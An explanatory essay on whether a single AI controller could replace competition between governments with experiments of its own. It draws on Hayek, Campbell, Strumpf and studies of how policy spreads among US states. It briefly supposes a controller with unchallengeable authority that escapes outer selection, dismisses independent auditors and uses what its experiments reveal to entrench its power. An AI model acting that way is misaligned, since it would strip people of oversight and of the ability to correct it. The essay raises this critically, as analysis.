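# Could one AI controller replace competition between governments with experiments of its own?

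## What would a single controller be replacing?

A jurisdiction is any territory with its own lawmaking authority, such as a country, state or city. Jurisdictional competition is rivalry between governments for residents, capital, standing or survival. It includes imitation, where one government tries a law, others watch, and some copy it. Many economists and philosophers think societies find good institutions largely through this competition. In 1742 David Hume attributed the flowering of the arts and sciences in ancient Greece to rivalry among its small neighbouring republics. *Learning through Institutional Competition* (Wohlgemuth, 2007) takes that passage as a starting point. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, wanted the state to collect and pass on the results of many people's trials "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis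 called the American states "laboratories" for new policy. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) lists later uses of the remark in the same court to defend state control over matters from medical marijuana to jury procedure.

Advanced AI might end this rivalry by putting a single controller in charge everywhere. A single controller is an AI system, or people directing one, with final authority over every territory and no rival able to resist or outlast it. The philosopher William MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought have written about related possibilities, including world government and "viatopia", MacAskill's word for a society well placed to reach a very good future. Suppose the controller worries about what the world has lost and proposes to pick a thousand towns, give each a different set of rules on housing, schools or policing,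 wait five years, and adopt whatever worked best everywhere else. This is a designed experiment, meaning a policy variation that the controller plans, authorises and scores.

Whether the thousand towns could stand in for rival states depends on what rival states were doing in the first place.

### Hayek's argument about discovery

The best-known answer comes from a lecture the economist Friedrich Hayek gave in Kiel in 1968, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). Hayek pointed out that nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry prize if they already knew who would win. He complained that economists studied markets as if everyone already knew the available goods, the costs and the buyers' preferences, which would make competition pure waste. He argued that competition is worthwhile only because it reveals facts that nobody knew beforehand, or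 that nobody would otherwise have used. Its value therefore lies in results that no one could have predicted or aimed at, and it works partly by disappointing people.

People have to discover through competition which things are scarce, and even which things count as goods. Much of the relevant knowledge is skill at spotting opportunities from changes in prices. People with this skill could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency" what they know, so a controller could not collect their knowledge with a questionnaire, however intelligent it was.

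Hayek then contrasted a market with an organisation. In an organisation, the managers consciously use means to serve a single ranking of ends. Only their knowledge affects the decisions, and every member has to serve their ranking. A market can use what all its participants know, and it serves their many conflicting purposes without anyone ranking them. A single controller would be the largest possible organisation in this sense.

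He did concede that a market produces less than people could if all their knowledge were available to a computer in one place, but he thought nobody knew how to reach that ideal. Advanced AI brings it closer for knowledge that somebody has recorded. It helps much less with knowledge that people have never put into words, and does not directly help with knowledge that will not exist until somebody tries something.

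Hayek himself pointed out a weakness in the argument. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would need to know the facts already, and then there would be no reason to compete. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition have learned more than others. Hayek thought the history of civilisation emphatically confirmed that they had, but that is weak evidence for so large a claim. The economist Ulrich Witt also objected, in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), that if nobody can foresee the consequences of innovation, its benefits are ambiguous too.

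### From firms to governments

Hayek was talking about firms. *Rational ignorance is not bliss* (Schnellenbach, 2007) credits a few later economists with extending his argument to governments. Among them were Vanberg and Kerber, whose *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1994) spelled out the mechanism. Lawmakers have to guess, because they cannot know in advance which rules will solve a problem or what their citizens will regard as a problem tomorrow. Workers and investment move from jurisdictions that guess badly to those that guess well, and the loss pushes governments to copy the leaders or invent something better. Legislators and voters also choose between institutions directly, taking into account how things have gone elsewhere. Both processes can go wrong because they depend on what people perceive.

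Vanberg and Kerber acknowledged that the analogy with market competition is loose. Moving to another country is much harder than changing shops. Nobody owns a jurisdiction and profits from improving it, so politicians have rather weak reasons to search for better rules. The limited pressure on governments comes largely from the minority of residents who can move easily, and from capital, which is more mobile than people.

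They also warned that rivalry favours whatever wins under the prevailing rules, and that governments can compete by military force, by export subsidies or by locking their own citizens in. Competition becomes a search for good institutions only if the rules reward governments for serving residents, a standard the two economists called "citizens sovereignty". A controller that abolished rivalry would therefore end some useful search, along with some predation that few people would miss.

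Michael Wohlgemuth, of the Walter Eucken Institut in Freiburg, treated institutions as hypotheses that may turn out to be false. A single government tests one set of laws at a time, and an opposition party's alternatives go untested until it wins. Wohlgemuth concluded that isolated, harmonised or centralised systems can learn only from consecutive trials, whereas competing jurisdictions can run trials at the same time. He also argued that a local failure does less harm than the failure of one grand scheme, for which his example was communism.

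The thousand towns are a counterexample to that conclusion. A central authority that deliberately varies its rules between towns also runs parallel trials, and it can keep a failure inside one town. Wohlgemuth's argument holds against uniform government, but he did not consider a central authority that chose to avoid uniformity. His point about reversing a policy holds up better. Competing jurisdictions that converge on the same policy can each abandon it later, whereas a town needs permission to depart from a policy that a central authority has set for everyone.

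Schnellenbach was more doubtful about this mechanism. Voters who don't plan to move have almost no reason to study how neighbouring governments are doing, because one vote is very unlikely to change the result. Migration can also mislead voters. Workers who leave a badly run region make labour scarcer there, which may raise wages, while their arrival in a well-run region may lower wages and make its voters lose faith in a policy that was working. Even so, he concluded that decentralised government produces more knowledge in the long run, because movement between regions keeps unsettling opinions that would otherwise harden. A single controller would have to create the disruption that keeps opinions open to change.

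### The five steps, and the tools on offer

The discovery function is the work that rivalry does, on these accounts, in producing knowledge nobody had beforehand about which institutions are good. Vanberg and Kerber described it as variation, selection and retention, a scheme they took from the American psychologist Donald Campbell. A comparison with designed experiments needs a slightly finer division:

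1. Producing variants. Somebody has to think of the different laws. Rival governments do this in separate legislatures with separate traditions, while a controller relies on its own designers or on whomever it invites.
2. Trying them, which means that actual people live under the rules for long enough to react.
3. Judging them. Under rivalry, migrants, investors, voters and foreign governments all judge, each by their own lights. The controller compares its towns on measures that it picked.
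4. Spreading or dropping them. Rivals imitate, or decline to. The controller issues an instruction.
5. Revising the goals by which people judge. Residents change their minds about what they want from a government, and under rivalry nobody has to approve the change before it affects who moves where. Hayek's remark that competition finds out which things are goods at all belongs here.

The division is between means, the policies people pick to reach a goal, and ends, the goals they use to score those policies. Most of the list is about finding better means, but the last step is about ends.

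The thousand-town plan could use any of three tools, which people easily confuse. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which towns get a rule. The two groups of towns then differ at the start only by luck, so the rule probably caused any large difference that appears later. In a simulation, the controller tries the rule on a computer model of a town, so nobody has to live under it. Under licensed local variation, the controller lets towns write their own rules within limits and can withdraw the licence. A policy pilot, in which a government tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere, may or may not involve a lottery.

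The tools help with different steps. A lottery is excellent for judging what a rule caused, but it produces no ideas for new rules. Local variation lets more people write rules, but it makes comparisons messier because towns that choose a rule tend to differ from towns that refuse it. Simulation lets bad ideas fail harmlessly, but a model contains only what its builders put into it, so it leaves out the unspoken knowledge Hayek described. Local variation comes closest to letting goals be revised, but only if the licence lets a town choose its own measures of success.

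### Campbell's experimenting society

Donald Campbell also wrote the fullest earlier statement of the proposal, *Methods for the Experimenting Society*. He presented it to American psychologists in 1971, and the paper circulated for two decades before a journal printed the original version in 1991. It describes a society that would try out solutions to its recurrent problems, evaluate the results without sentiment, and move on to something else when a reform failed. This society would explore possibilities in action as well as, or even instead of, "in thought and simulation". Campbell wrote that no such society existed, but he thought one might emerge in places as different as Finland, Yugoslavia, Chile and the United States.

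Campbell distinguished this from ordinary planning, in which a planner designs a programme from the best available theory and never uses the programme to check the theory. He saw this habit in Marxist states and among government and industrial planners everywhere. By his standard, a controller that never tested its model of society would be dogmatic, even if the model were excellent.

Campbell required the society to be decentralised wherever feasible. Different administrative units would try different reforms, "either through autonomy or deliberate diversifications", and each would check for itself the ideas it borrowed from others. The second option would let a controller order the variety from the centre. But Campbell also expected the units' partial autonomy to supply some of the competitive criticism on which scientific objectivity depends, and towns that only carry out assigned rules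 are poorly placed to supply any.

Campbell also wanted the public to have access to the records behind each decision and to be able to demand recounts, audits and fresh analyses. Powers would be separate enough for citizens to bring meaningful lawsuits against the government, and people outside the bureaucracy could dispute official findings and propose their own experiments. He estimated that splitting a large trial between two contractors, each working independently at half the scale, might add 25% to 50% to the budget. He also suggested an Institute for Critical Reanalysis, where 20 to 50 salaried civil servants would be expected to write dissenting reports, and a year's pay for any researcher who lost a job. He wrote that if these ideas seemed extreme and expensive, that properly conveyed how much he thought objectivity mattered. The critics he envisaged could also have turned to courts,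 a legislature and universities.

The society's goals would also be open to challenge. It would state ideals but would not dogmatically defend "the value and truth of these goals and methods" against contrary evidence or criticism. Popular preference would help set the goals.

Campbell observed that randomised trials work best where the experimenter has "most complete and arbitrary control" over the participants, as in prisons and armies. A single controller would come closer to that than any government has, so it could run better trials than anyone else, but that much control should alarm the participants. Janousek had already complained that random assignment turns citizens into "subjects" in the monarchist's sense. Campbell largely conceded the point and decided that policy experiments should use no procedure that would be unacceptable in regular government, even if this made the results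 less accurate. One compromise was to invite people by lottery and leave them free to refuse. In a study that offered arrested juveniles a lawyer, only 60% accepted. An unbiased comparison has to count the refusers along with everyone else invited, which makes any effect look smaller.

The controller might be better than competing governments at evaluating its programmes honestly. Campbell described an "overadvocacy trap", in which backers exaggerate how sure they are that a programme will work so that it gets adopted at all. An honest evaluation then threatens their careers. Competition for office makes this worse. Campbell had once hoped that politicians would promise policy A for five years and policy B if A failed, but by 1971 he thought a tentative candidate would lose to a confident one. A controller with no rivals has no election to win and less need to oversell. Its officials would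 still fear evaluation, because the figures used to judge a programme can also be used to judge the people running it.

Campbell also considered handing the decisions to a board of experts, or to a computerised process with detailed knowledge of what the public values. That is a fair description of a well-meaning AI controller. He rejected the idea because such a body would hide from the public how ambiguous the evidence was, and its members would settle among themselves the questions that most concerned legislators and voters. He wanted experts to report what had happened and leave the weighing to politics.

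Campbell also knew that the experimental method suits small changes. It requires a stable government and stable record-keeping, and each experiment must be small enough to leave the framework of society intact. He left open the dispute between gradual reformers, who would say that enough small improvements can lead anywhere, and revolutionaries, who would say that the framework is the problem.

He was equally unsure about the project as a whole. He wrote that its own methodologists should "keep open the possibility that we will end up opposing it", and he closed by asking whether anyone really wanted "this monster of measurement and experimentation". According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of the version published in 1998, he by then envisioned a network of local communities that might produce a hundred experiments in five years and check one another's results, but he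 still called for organised scepticism before anyone advocated the idea wholeheartedly.

### Three objections to the controller's version

The objections to the thousand-town plan arise because a controller could copy much of Campbell's method without meeting his conditions.

A single controller can test many versions of housing law, but it scores every town against the same goals. If it ranks economic growth above privacy, a town that protects privacy and grows slowly will lose, and the result will be recorded as a finding about privacy law even though it depends on the controller's ranking. The controller could instead aim for whatever residents want, but it would still have to decide how to measure that.

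Another objection is that a single controller might have no independent evaluators, meaning judges of its results whom it cannot appoint, punish or overrule. Rival governments are clumsy evaluators, but they are independent. France can look at a German law and decline to copy it, and Germany cannot overrule that decision. People who leave are also independent evaluators if they move to a jurisdiction that the first does not control, but a family that moves between two of the controller's towns has not done that. Unless the controller can somehow bind itself, it can dismiss any auditor, statistician or dissenting analyst.

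The remaining objection applies even to a controller that is sincere, willing to change its goals and eager for criticism. Its goals also determine what it measures, so if they are mistaken, it can make a serious error while every indicator shows excellent results. Rival governments have no special insight into their own mistakes either, but they face outer selection, the removal or replacement of a decision-maker by forces it does not control, such as bankruptcy, conquest or mass departure. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that such crude outer losses keep sophisticated internal planning tied to reality. A controller that nobody can outlast would not face outer selection.

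The strength of these objections depends on how well competition between governments works in practice. Hayek insisted on judging markets "from the bottom up", against what other available methods could achieve, and thought it unfair to judge them against an unattainable ideal. A controller's experiments should likewise be compared with real competition. If governments seldom study one another, or copy the wrong things when they do, the thousand towns have a lower standard to meet.

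## Do rival governments really learn from one another?

A better law can spread from one jurisdiction to another because residents and investors move, because voters compare governments, or because officials copy. Most of the evidence on all three comes from the United States. The states share a language, a currency and a national press, so they should learn from one another more easily than governments elsewhere do.

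### When people and money move

In economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, households move to the jurisdiction whose mix of taxes and services they prefer, and a government whose mix compares badly loses residents. Nobody has to understand why a policy works, because families only need to see that they would be better off elsewhere and governments only need to see their revenue fall.

Economists who tested this usually assumed that each state competes with the states on its borders. De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2019), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, instead used tax records from 48 states between 1962 and 2015 to infer which states respond to which. They found that a state's taxes changed by about 60% of the average change in the states that influenced it. But 63% of the links between bordering states did not matter for taxes, and 65 links ran between states that don't share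 a border. Influence mostly ran one way. Delaware influenced the most states, while Minnesota, New Jersey, New Mexico, Vermont and Wisconsin influenced none.

Tax havens such as Delaware had unusual influence, but household migration between two states did not reliably predict a link between them. So the pressure seems to come more from mobile money than from families looking for a well-run place to live. We learn nothing about Delaware's schools or courts when a company sets up a subsidiary there to cut its tax bill. Governments under this pressure learn what attracts taxable income. That overlaps with what is good for residents, but it can also produce a race to the bottom, as de Paula and colleagues acknowledged.

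It is also unclear how strong this pressure is. In *Incumbent Behavior*, Besley and Case (1992) mention a 1991 survey in which leading industrialists ranked taxes only twelfth among their reasons for choosing a location. They thought elections might discipline governments more readily than departures would.

### Yardstick competition

Voters have trouble judging a government because they can't see what public services ought to cost. If taxes go up, the governor may be wasting money, or medical costs may have risen for everyone. Voters can judge better by comparing their state with a neighbouring one that faces the same costs. The competition that these comparisons create between governments is called yardstick competition. Schnellenbach lists the French economist Pierre Salmon, writing in 1987, among the first to argue that it gives governments a reason to experiment and learn.

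Besley and Case modelled how voters use this comparison. Good politicians provide a service at cost, bad ones overcharge and keep the excess, and voters see only the tax. Let *p* be the chance that a politician is good, and *F* the chance that costs are low enough for the overcharge to go unnoticed. A voter who looks only at home re-elects a bad governor with probability (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the voter can also see the tax in a neighbouring state with identical costs and a good governor, the difference in taxes exposes the bad one. A bad governor is then re-elected only when both are bad and the overcharge goes unnoticed, with probability (1 − *p*)² × *F*. If half of all politicians are good, the comparison halves the risk of re-electing a bad one.

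The effect on taxes is less clear when bad governors can choose how much to take. Some take less to keep their taxes in line with their neighbours'. Others give up on re-election and take as much as they can in their first term, so taxes may rise for a while even though voters remove more bad governors.

Besley and Case looked at US governors' re-election bids between 1960 and 1989. A tax rise made a governor more likely to lose, but a similar rise in neighbouring states cancelled almost all of that effect. Governors seemed to know this. When neighbours raised taxes by a dollar, a state raised its own by 15 cents on one measure of taxes and 7 cents on another, though other estimation methods gave much larger figures. These numbers are rough, because one of the two data sets covers only 85 elections, and in the other the estimated protection from neighbours' tax rises is only about one and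 a half times its standard error, which is weak by the usual conventions.

Governments may also match their neighbours' taxes for reasons that have nothing to do with voters. Yardstick competition should not affect governors who cannot legally run again, because they have no votes to lose. De Paula and colleagues found that states still responded to one another's taxes under such governors, although they could measure the effect less precisely. They also found one sign that voters do compare governors. Two states were less likely to be linked in this way if their governors belonged to the same party, perhaps because voters compare their own governor with those from the other party.

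Taxes are an easy case, though, because they come as a single number and anyone can see whether it went up. The 1992 working paper had a hint that voters compare income growth too, but Schnellenbach reports that the published *Incumbent behavior* (Besley and Case 1995) found no significant effect on voting from regional differences in income or unemployment. He concluded that voters use their neighbours to keep politicians honest about taxes but don't learn much about economic policy from them. The model also assumes that every state provides services of the same quality. If voters behaved as it describes, they would think a governor who raised taxes to pay for much better schools was corrupt.

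Schnellenbach's model could explain why the learning stops there. In it, people who can't affect policy pick up their economic opinions from those around them. Most are inclined to agree with the majority, so a majority opinion sustains itself, and only widespread disappointment shifts it. The people with the best reason to investigate other regions are those willing to move. Once they find somewhere better, they leave and no longer take part in the debate at home, so those who remain in it are disproportionately happy with current policy.

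Voters might still take notice when their own wages change, since migration affects what the people left behind can earn. But only one of the four possible patterns of wage changes in Schnellenbach's model has wages falling in the badly run region and rising in the well-run one, and by standard economics it is the least likely. Schnellenbach did not test this theory. The evidence on taxes suggests that voters are less passive than he assumes, at least when the comparison is simple.

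### What officials copy

Officials have more reason than voters to know what other governments are doing, but they may copy a policy for several reasons. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) distinguishes learning, where policymakers respond to a policy's success or failure elsewhere, from emulation, where they respond to whether it seems appropriate. Only learning provides the benefit that defenders of competition between governments expect from copying.

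The best-known evidence of learning concerns the Children's Health Insurance Program, under which American states run subsidised insurance for children with federal help. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, compared every pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether the first had changed its programme to be more like the second's. States imitated successful programmes more than failing ones. Success influenced imitation most when the changes lowered costs, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies. States also imitated others that resembled them in politics, population and budget, which is sensible if a policy is more likely to work in similar conditions.

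*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke) later used simulations to show that the method can mistake independent adoption for imitation. If ten states adopt a law independently, the tenth will look like an imitator because it has moved towards the other nine. This flaw could have produced Volden's main result only if the successful states also tended to adopt early, so it weakens the finding but does not refute it. The wider field has similar measurement problems. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 articles on the spread of policies and found researchers using the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same mechanism.

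Experiments avoid some of this. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, described other towns' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to American local officials and asked whether they wanted to learn more. The policies leaned left, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones. The gap closed when the researchers added that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had tried it. In the end, about two-thirds of the conservatives wanted to learn more. In Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that mayors would pay to see the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs when they saw them. The mayors sensibly gave more weight to larger studies, but they gave studies from poor countries no more weight than studies from rich ones, which is harder to defend if they wanted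 to know what would work in their own towns.

So officials can learn, and many want to. But officials who ask to hear more may still not pass a law, and in both experiments a researcher had already done the hard part, which was finding out what worked and telling them. Legislators normally hear about other states' successes from people who have something to gain.

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) gives the broadest picture of what legislators do. It tracks 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020 and estimates how a state's chance of adopting a law in a given year depended on which other states already had it. In the 1970s, the odds were about 43% higher if the law was heavily concentrated among nearby states, but only about 11% higher if it was concentrated among states with similar presidential voting. By the 2010s, the figure for nearby states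 had barely changed, at about 52%, while the figure for similar voting had risen to 62%. The strongest predictor was a new one, party control of state government. Where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, a state's odds of adopting a law were about 90% higher if the law was concentrated among other states under the same party's control.

To illustrate the change, DellaVigna and Kim simulated a law that California introduces in 2000. The law spreads mainly through the West when states follow the adoption patterns of the 1990s. When they follow those of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and neighbouring Arizona is less likely to adopt it.

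Party politics can keep states from adopting a policy that would benefit their residents, as happened with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When Medicaid began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and 37 within two, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states money to cover more adults, with the federal government paying the whole bill for the newly eligible until 2016 and 90% of it afterwards. Republican states held back, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

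Governments of the same party may have innocent reasons for adopting the same laws. A government has good reason to closely watch others that share its goals, and same-party governments may also arrive at the same law separately because their voters want similar things. *How do public officials learn about policy?* raises the second possibility as a problem for observational studies in general. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of what each state's voters wanted, along with migration between states, to their analysis, the link with party control hardly changed. They also found that in the years after one party took full control of a state, the state became about two percentage points more likely to adopt laws leaning that party's way than laws leaning the other way. The usual chance of adopting a law was around 5% a year. Before 1990, a change of control had no such effect.

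The researchers could not tell whether most of the 602 laws worked. In a smaller group that economists had evaluated, party had come to matter more in the adoption of both effective and ineffective laws. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states keep what works and drop what doesn't, though it doesn't prove that officials ignore results. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States (2024)* gives cannabis legalisation and voter identification laws as examples of policies that states may adopt because fellow partisans elsewhere did so first.

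Cities and towns may be less partisan than states. *Local Partisan Polarization (2026)* reports that party divisions reach local politics and may be growing there, but many studies find only modest effects on what local governments do. If so, cities and towns are better places than states to look for governments learning from one another.

### Who runs the experiments, and what they learn

Some American legal scholars question the idea of states as laboratories because they doubt that state officials think up the experiments. Many state legislators have short sessions, small budgets and little expert help, and copying a proven law is cheaper and safer than inventing one. Yet states keep producing new laws, and these scholars think this is because outside organisations write them.

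In Iowa, for example, Republicans won full control of the state government in 2016, for the first time in nearly two decades, and soon rewrote the law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that supplies legislators with ready-made bills. The Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a national libertarian group, campaigned for legislators to pledge their support. DellaVigna and Kim name the Council as one possible reason party now matters so much.

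Who drafts a law may not matter much for discovering what works, so long as people with different ideas draft different laws. But a national organisation that already believes in its bill will push it in every state where it has influence, and has little reason to wait and see how the law works in Iowa.

In *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017), the legal scholar Livermore argued that governments may learn well from one another but learn the wrong things. When a few cities ban plastic bags, other cities can find out whether less waste goes to landfill or whether shops just hand out thicker bags, which Livermore calls deliberative information. Each new trial also produces political information. Politicians can find out whether councillors who opposed the ban lost their seats, and bag manufacturers can find out which advertisements worked. Incumbents can use this information to entrench themselves,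 and activists can use it to push through policies that most voters would reject if they were paying attention. A state has too little reason to produce useful knowledge because others get most of the benefit, and Livermore argued that states similarly produce too much of the harmful kind because others bear most of the harm.

There is some evidence that governments pay attention to political information. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries and found that right-wing governments tended to be more sensitive to how such cuts had affected other governments' election results.

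A single controller has no elections to win, but it would still learn from its thousand towns which measures people resist and what makes them stop resisting. It could use that knowledge to keep power, as an incumbent governor could. For water pollution, Livermore preferred that the federal government encourage states to experiment while enforcing a national minimum. That is close to licensed local variation, and it suggests that some central management can improve on leaving states to experiment on their own, though the federal government he had in mind answers to courts and voters.

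### The standard to beat

Competing governments therefore set a fairly low standard for learning from results. They do produce a lot of trials. DellaVigna and Kim found 170 papers that used differences between state policies to study some effect, among 11,316 economics working papers issued between 2012 and 2021. But nobody planned these trials, and their results are hard to interpret. For example, comparing states that expanded Medicaid with states that refused largely means comparing Democratic states with Republican ones. Comparing how each group changed over time helps, but researchers still can't rule out that something else changed along with the law.

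One advantage of competing governments is that more people get to judge whether a law's effects are good. To sort laws into effective and ineffective, DellaVigna and Kim had to decide which outcomes were desirable, and they generally adopted the view of the researchers who had studied each law. One law required teenagers to get a parent's consent for an abortion. The researchers considered the resulting fall in abortions probably harmful, because it probably meant more unintended births. Many legislators would consider that fall the whole purpose of the law, and a state that agrees with them can keep the law however economists rate it.

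## Would one controller try more policies than rivals do?

The strongest formal argument for a single controller is that it should be willing to run policy trials that no rival government would. When a state tries a new policy, it bears the harm if the policy fails, but every other state can learn from the result. This benefit to other states is called a learning externality. It gives each government a reason to wait for another to go first, which economists call free-riding. Rival governments may therefore run too few experiments, however well they learn from the ones they do run. A single controller would count the benefits to every jurisdiction when deciding whether to run a trial.

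### What a trial is worth

*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) presents a simple model of the problem with two regions and two periods. In each period, a region uses either a safe policy, which yields 0, or an experimental one, which yields θ plus random noise. θ is the experimental policy's true value, which nobody observes directly. People start with an estimate of θ that averages *m*, and they update it after seeing the first period's results. In the second period, a region uses the experimental policy only if the updated estimate is above zero.

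Because a region can drop a policy that disappoints, it may be worth trying one that will probably turn out badly. Before the trial, nobody knows where the updated estimate will end up. It will fall somewhere around *m*, with a standard deviation *s* that is larger when the trial is more informative. The expected payoff in the second period is

*V* = *m*Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s*φ(*m*/*s*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Φ(*m*/*s*) is also the probability that the updated estimate comes out positive. If *m* is negative and nobody runs a trial, the region sticks to the safe policy and gets 0. In that case *V* is the value of information, meaning how much better the region expects its decision to be, by its own goals, after seeing the evidence.

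Suppose the two regions are identical, so θ is the same in both. People expect the experimental policy to lose 0.25 a period, but they are very unsure, with a variance of 1 around that estimate. The noise also has a variance of 1, and a payoff in the second period counts 0.9 times as much as one in the first. One trial then gives *s*² = 1/2, and *V* is about 0.175.

A region that counts only its own payoff expects to lose about 0.09 from running the trial (−0.25 + 0.9 × 0.175), so it doesn't run it. Its neighbour makes the same calculation and doesn't either.

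If a central government runs both regions but must treat them alike, it can run the trial in both or in neither. Two trials are more informative than one, so *s*² rises to 2/3 and *V* to about 0.216, but the government also bears the expected loss twice. Its total is 2 × (−0.25 + 0.9 × 0.216), or about −0.11, so it doesn't experiment.

Only a controller that can treat the regions differently finds out whether the policy works. It runs the trial in one region and uses the result in both, so it bears the loss once and gets the value of the information twice. The total is −0.25 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.175, or about +0.06.

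When a policy is more promising, each rival may be willing to try it alone, yet it's possible that neither does. Suppose the expected loss is 0.15 a period. A region now expects to gain 0.04 from running the trial if its neighbour won't. If its neighbour will, the region expects to gain 0.08 by joining in but 0.19 by waiting for the result, so it would rather wait. In the equilibrium Strumpf concentrates on, each region experiments with the probability that makes the other indifferent between experimenting and waiting. Here that probability is about 27%, which leaves a 53% chance that neither region experiments.

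The table gives the expected total for both regions in each case.

| Expected loss in a trial period | Two rival regions | Centre that must act uniformly | Controller that can treat regions differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 (no trial) | 0 (no trial) | +0.06 (one trial) |
| 0.15 | +0.11 (each tries it with 27% probability) | +0.16 (two trials) | +0.23 (one trial) |

The controller's advantage grows with the number of places that can use a result. If a thousand identical towns faced the policy with an expected loss of 0.25, Strumpf's formula implies that a controller should test it in about 26 of them. If the towns governed themselves, none would test it, because each would still expect to lose 0.09. Real towns differ, and the more they differ, the less each can learn from the tests.

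Rivals could fix some of this themselves. In the example with an expected loss of 0.25, the region that runs the trial loses 0.09 by its own accounting, while its neighbour gains 0.16. If the neighbour pays it anything between those amounts, both come out ahead. In the example with an expected loss of 0.15, they only need to agree on who goes first to do exactly as well as the controller. Strumpf showed that a simple tax could produce the best outcome, if a region that plays safe while its neighbour experiments pays the tax to that neighbour. But somebody has to enforce the tax, and with many governments, each would like the others to pay.

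### Does the centre have to act uniformly?

Strumpf worked out what a controller free to treat regions differently would do, and called it the social optimum, but his main results compare rivals with a centre that must use one policy everywhere. Even that centre experiments more than rivals do if the regions are similar enough, because a policy that works in one region will probably work in another and because similar regions are more tempted to free-ride. The difference also grows with the number of regions.

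The result can change when there are several experimental policies to try. A centre that must apply the same policy everywhere can test only one at a time. Rival regions may each choose a different one, since a region learns little by repeating its neighbour's trial. Free-riding on each other's results then helps to produce the variety that Brandeis hoped for.

Rivals have this advantage only because the model assumes the centre must use the same policy everywhere. A controller without that restriction could order any pattern of trials rivals would choose, as well as patterns they would never choose. If it has the same information and goals as the rivals, it cannot do worse than they do.

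Strumpf gave four reasons for the restriction. Constitutions may protect regional powers, as the Tenth Amendment does in the United States. Voters in the regions that get the least promising experiments may try to block them. A central government may struggle to monitor many policies at once. Finally, he wrote that central policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform.

If nobody can resist the controller, the constitutional and political obstacles disappear, though people living under its worst experiments may want them back. Advanced AI might make monitoring much easier, as long as the information coming from the towns is accurate. Cai and Treisman thought the claim about practice was simply wrong. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years and raised the concern that the government would run out of untouched places to use. The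 schemes included payments to keep teenagers in school in 15 areas and treatment sentences for minor drug offenders in four towns. Even the Soviet government experimented this way in the 1970s, when it let Eduard Shevardnadze, who was running Soviet Georgia, try Hungarian-style farm management. The experiment spread through the republic and by 1982 had become a model for the whole country.

Cai and Treisman therefore considered Strumpf's assumption unrealistic. They also argued that models comparing one central search for good policies with many parallel ones are really about which strategy a centre should choose, since even the most centralised state can order its agents to run different experiments in parallel. This seems right. Like a federation, a central government can run fifty trials at once and learn faster than it would from one.

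Rivalry might still produce more experiments if politicians gain personally from being first. In 1998 the governor of Wisconsin, Tommy Thompson, said governors were "so darn competitive" that they would not let a neighbouring state get ahead of them on welfare. When Strumpf added a bonus for the more successful politician to his model, regions experimented more if voters rewarded the best experiment. They experimented less if voters rewarded the best current result, however a politician got it, because the safe policy would usually look better this year than an experiment with a negative expected payoff. The American voters Besley and Case studied seemed to compare this year's taxes, which is closer to rewarding current results.

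### A hundred rounds of trial and error

Two periods are too few to show how knowledge builds up. A 100-period computer simulation of a federal system shows a large advantage for decentralisation, but it also limits the centre to trying one policy at a time.

The simulation has eight policies, each starting with a score of 1. In every period, each government draws a new version of each policy it controls. The new version is 1% better on average, but the draw has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is often worse. Where local jurisdictions control a policy, they then compare results and move halfway towards the best. The central government has nobody to copy, but it can move halfway back towards its old policy if the new one is worse.

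Over 50,000 runs, the average score after 100 periods was 3.72 when the centre controlled everything. (A steady gain of 1% would have produced only about 2.7, so even half-correcting its mistakes helped the centre a good deal.) When local jurisdictions controlled everything, the average depended on how many of them there were:

| Local jurisdictions | Average score after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.77 |
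| 8 | 9.72 |
| 12 | 10.73 |
| 16 | 11.40 |
| 20 | 11.90 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few jurisdictions. Going from four to eight adds almost 2 points, while going from 16 to 20 adds only 0.5. Decentralisation also makes bad outcomes rarer, because jurisdictions that draw a poor policy can copy a better one. The standard deviation between runs was 6.4% of the average under full centralisation and 1.0% with 20 jurisdictions.

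These advantages remain under some complications. If two of the eight policies are impossible to copy, four jurisdictions still reach 6.51. If some policies work slightly less well when a jurisdiction copies them from different places, the four reach 7.22. Giving the centre policies that perform 40% better from the start, to represent economies of scale, raises its final score only to 4.65.

A centre that tries one policy at a time can beat competing jurisdictions only if it is much better at inventing policies. With an expected gain of 1.5% a period, against 1% for the local jurisdictions, it scores 5.40, well below the score for four jurisdictions. At 2% it scores 8.19 and beats four jurisdictions but not eight or twelve. At 2.5% it scores 12.79 and beats all of them. The centre's expected gain therefore needs to be between one and a half and two and a half times that of the local jurisdictions,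 depending on how many it replaces.

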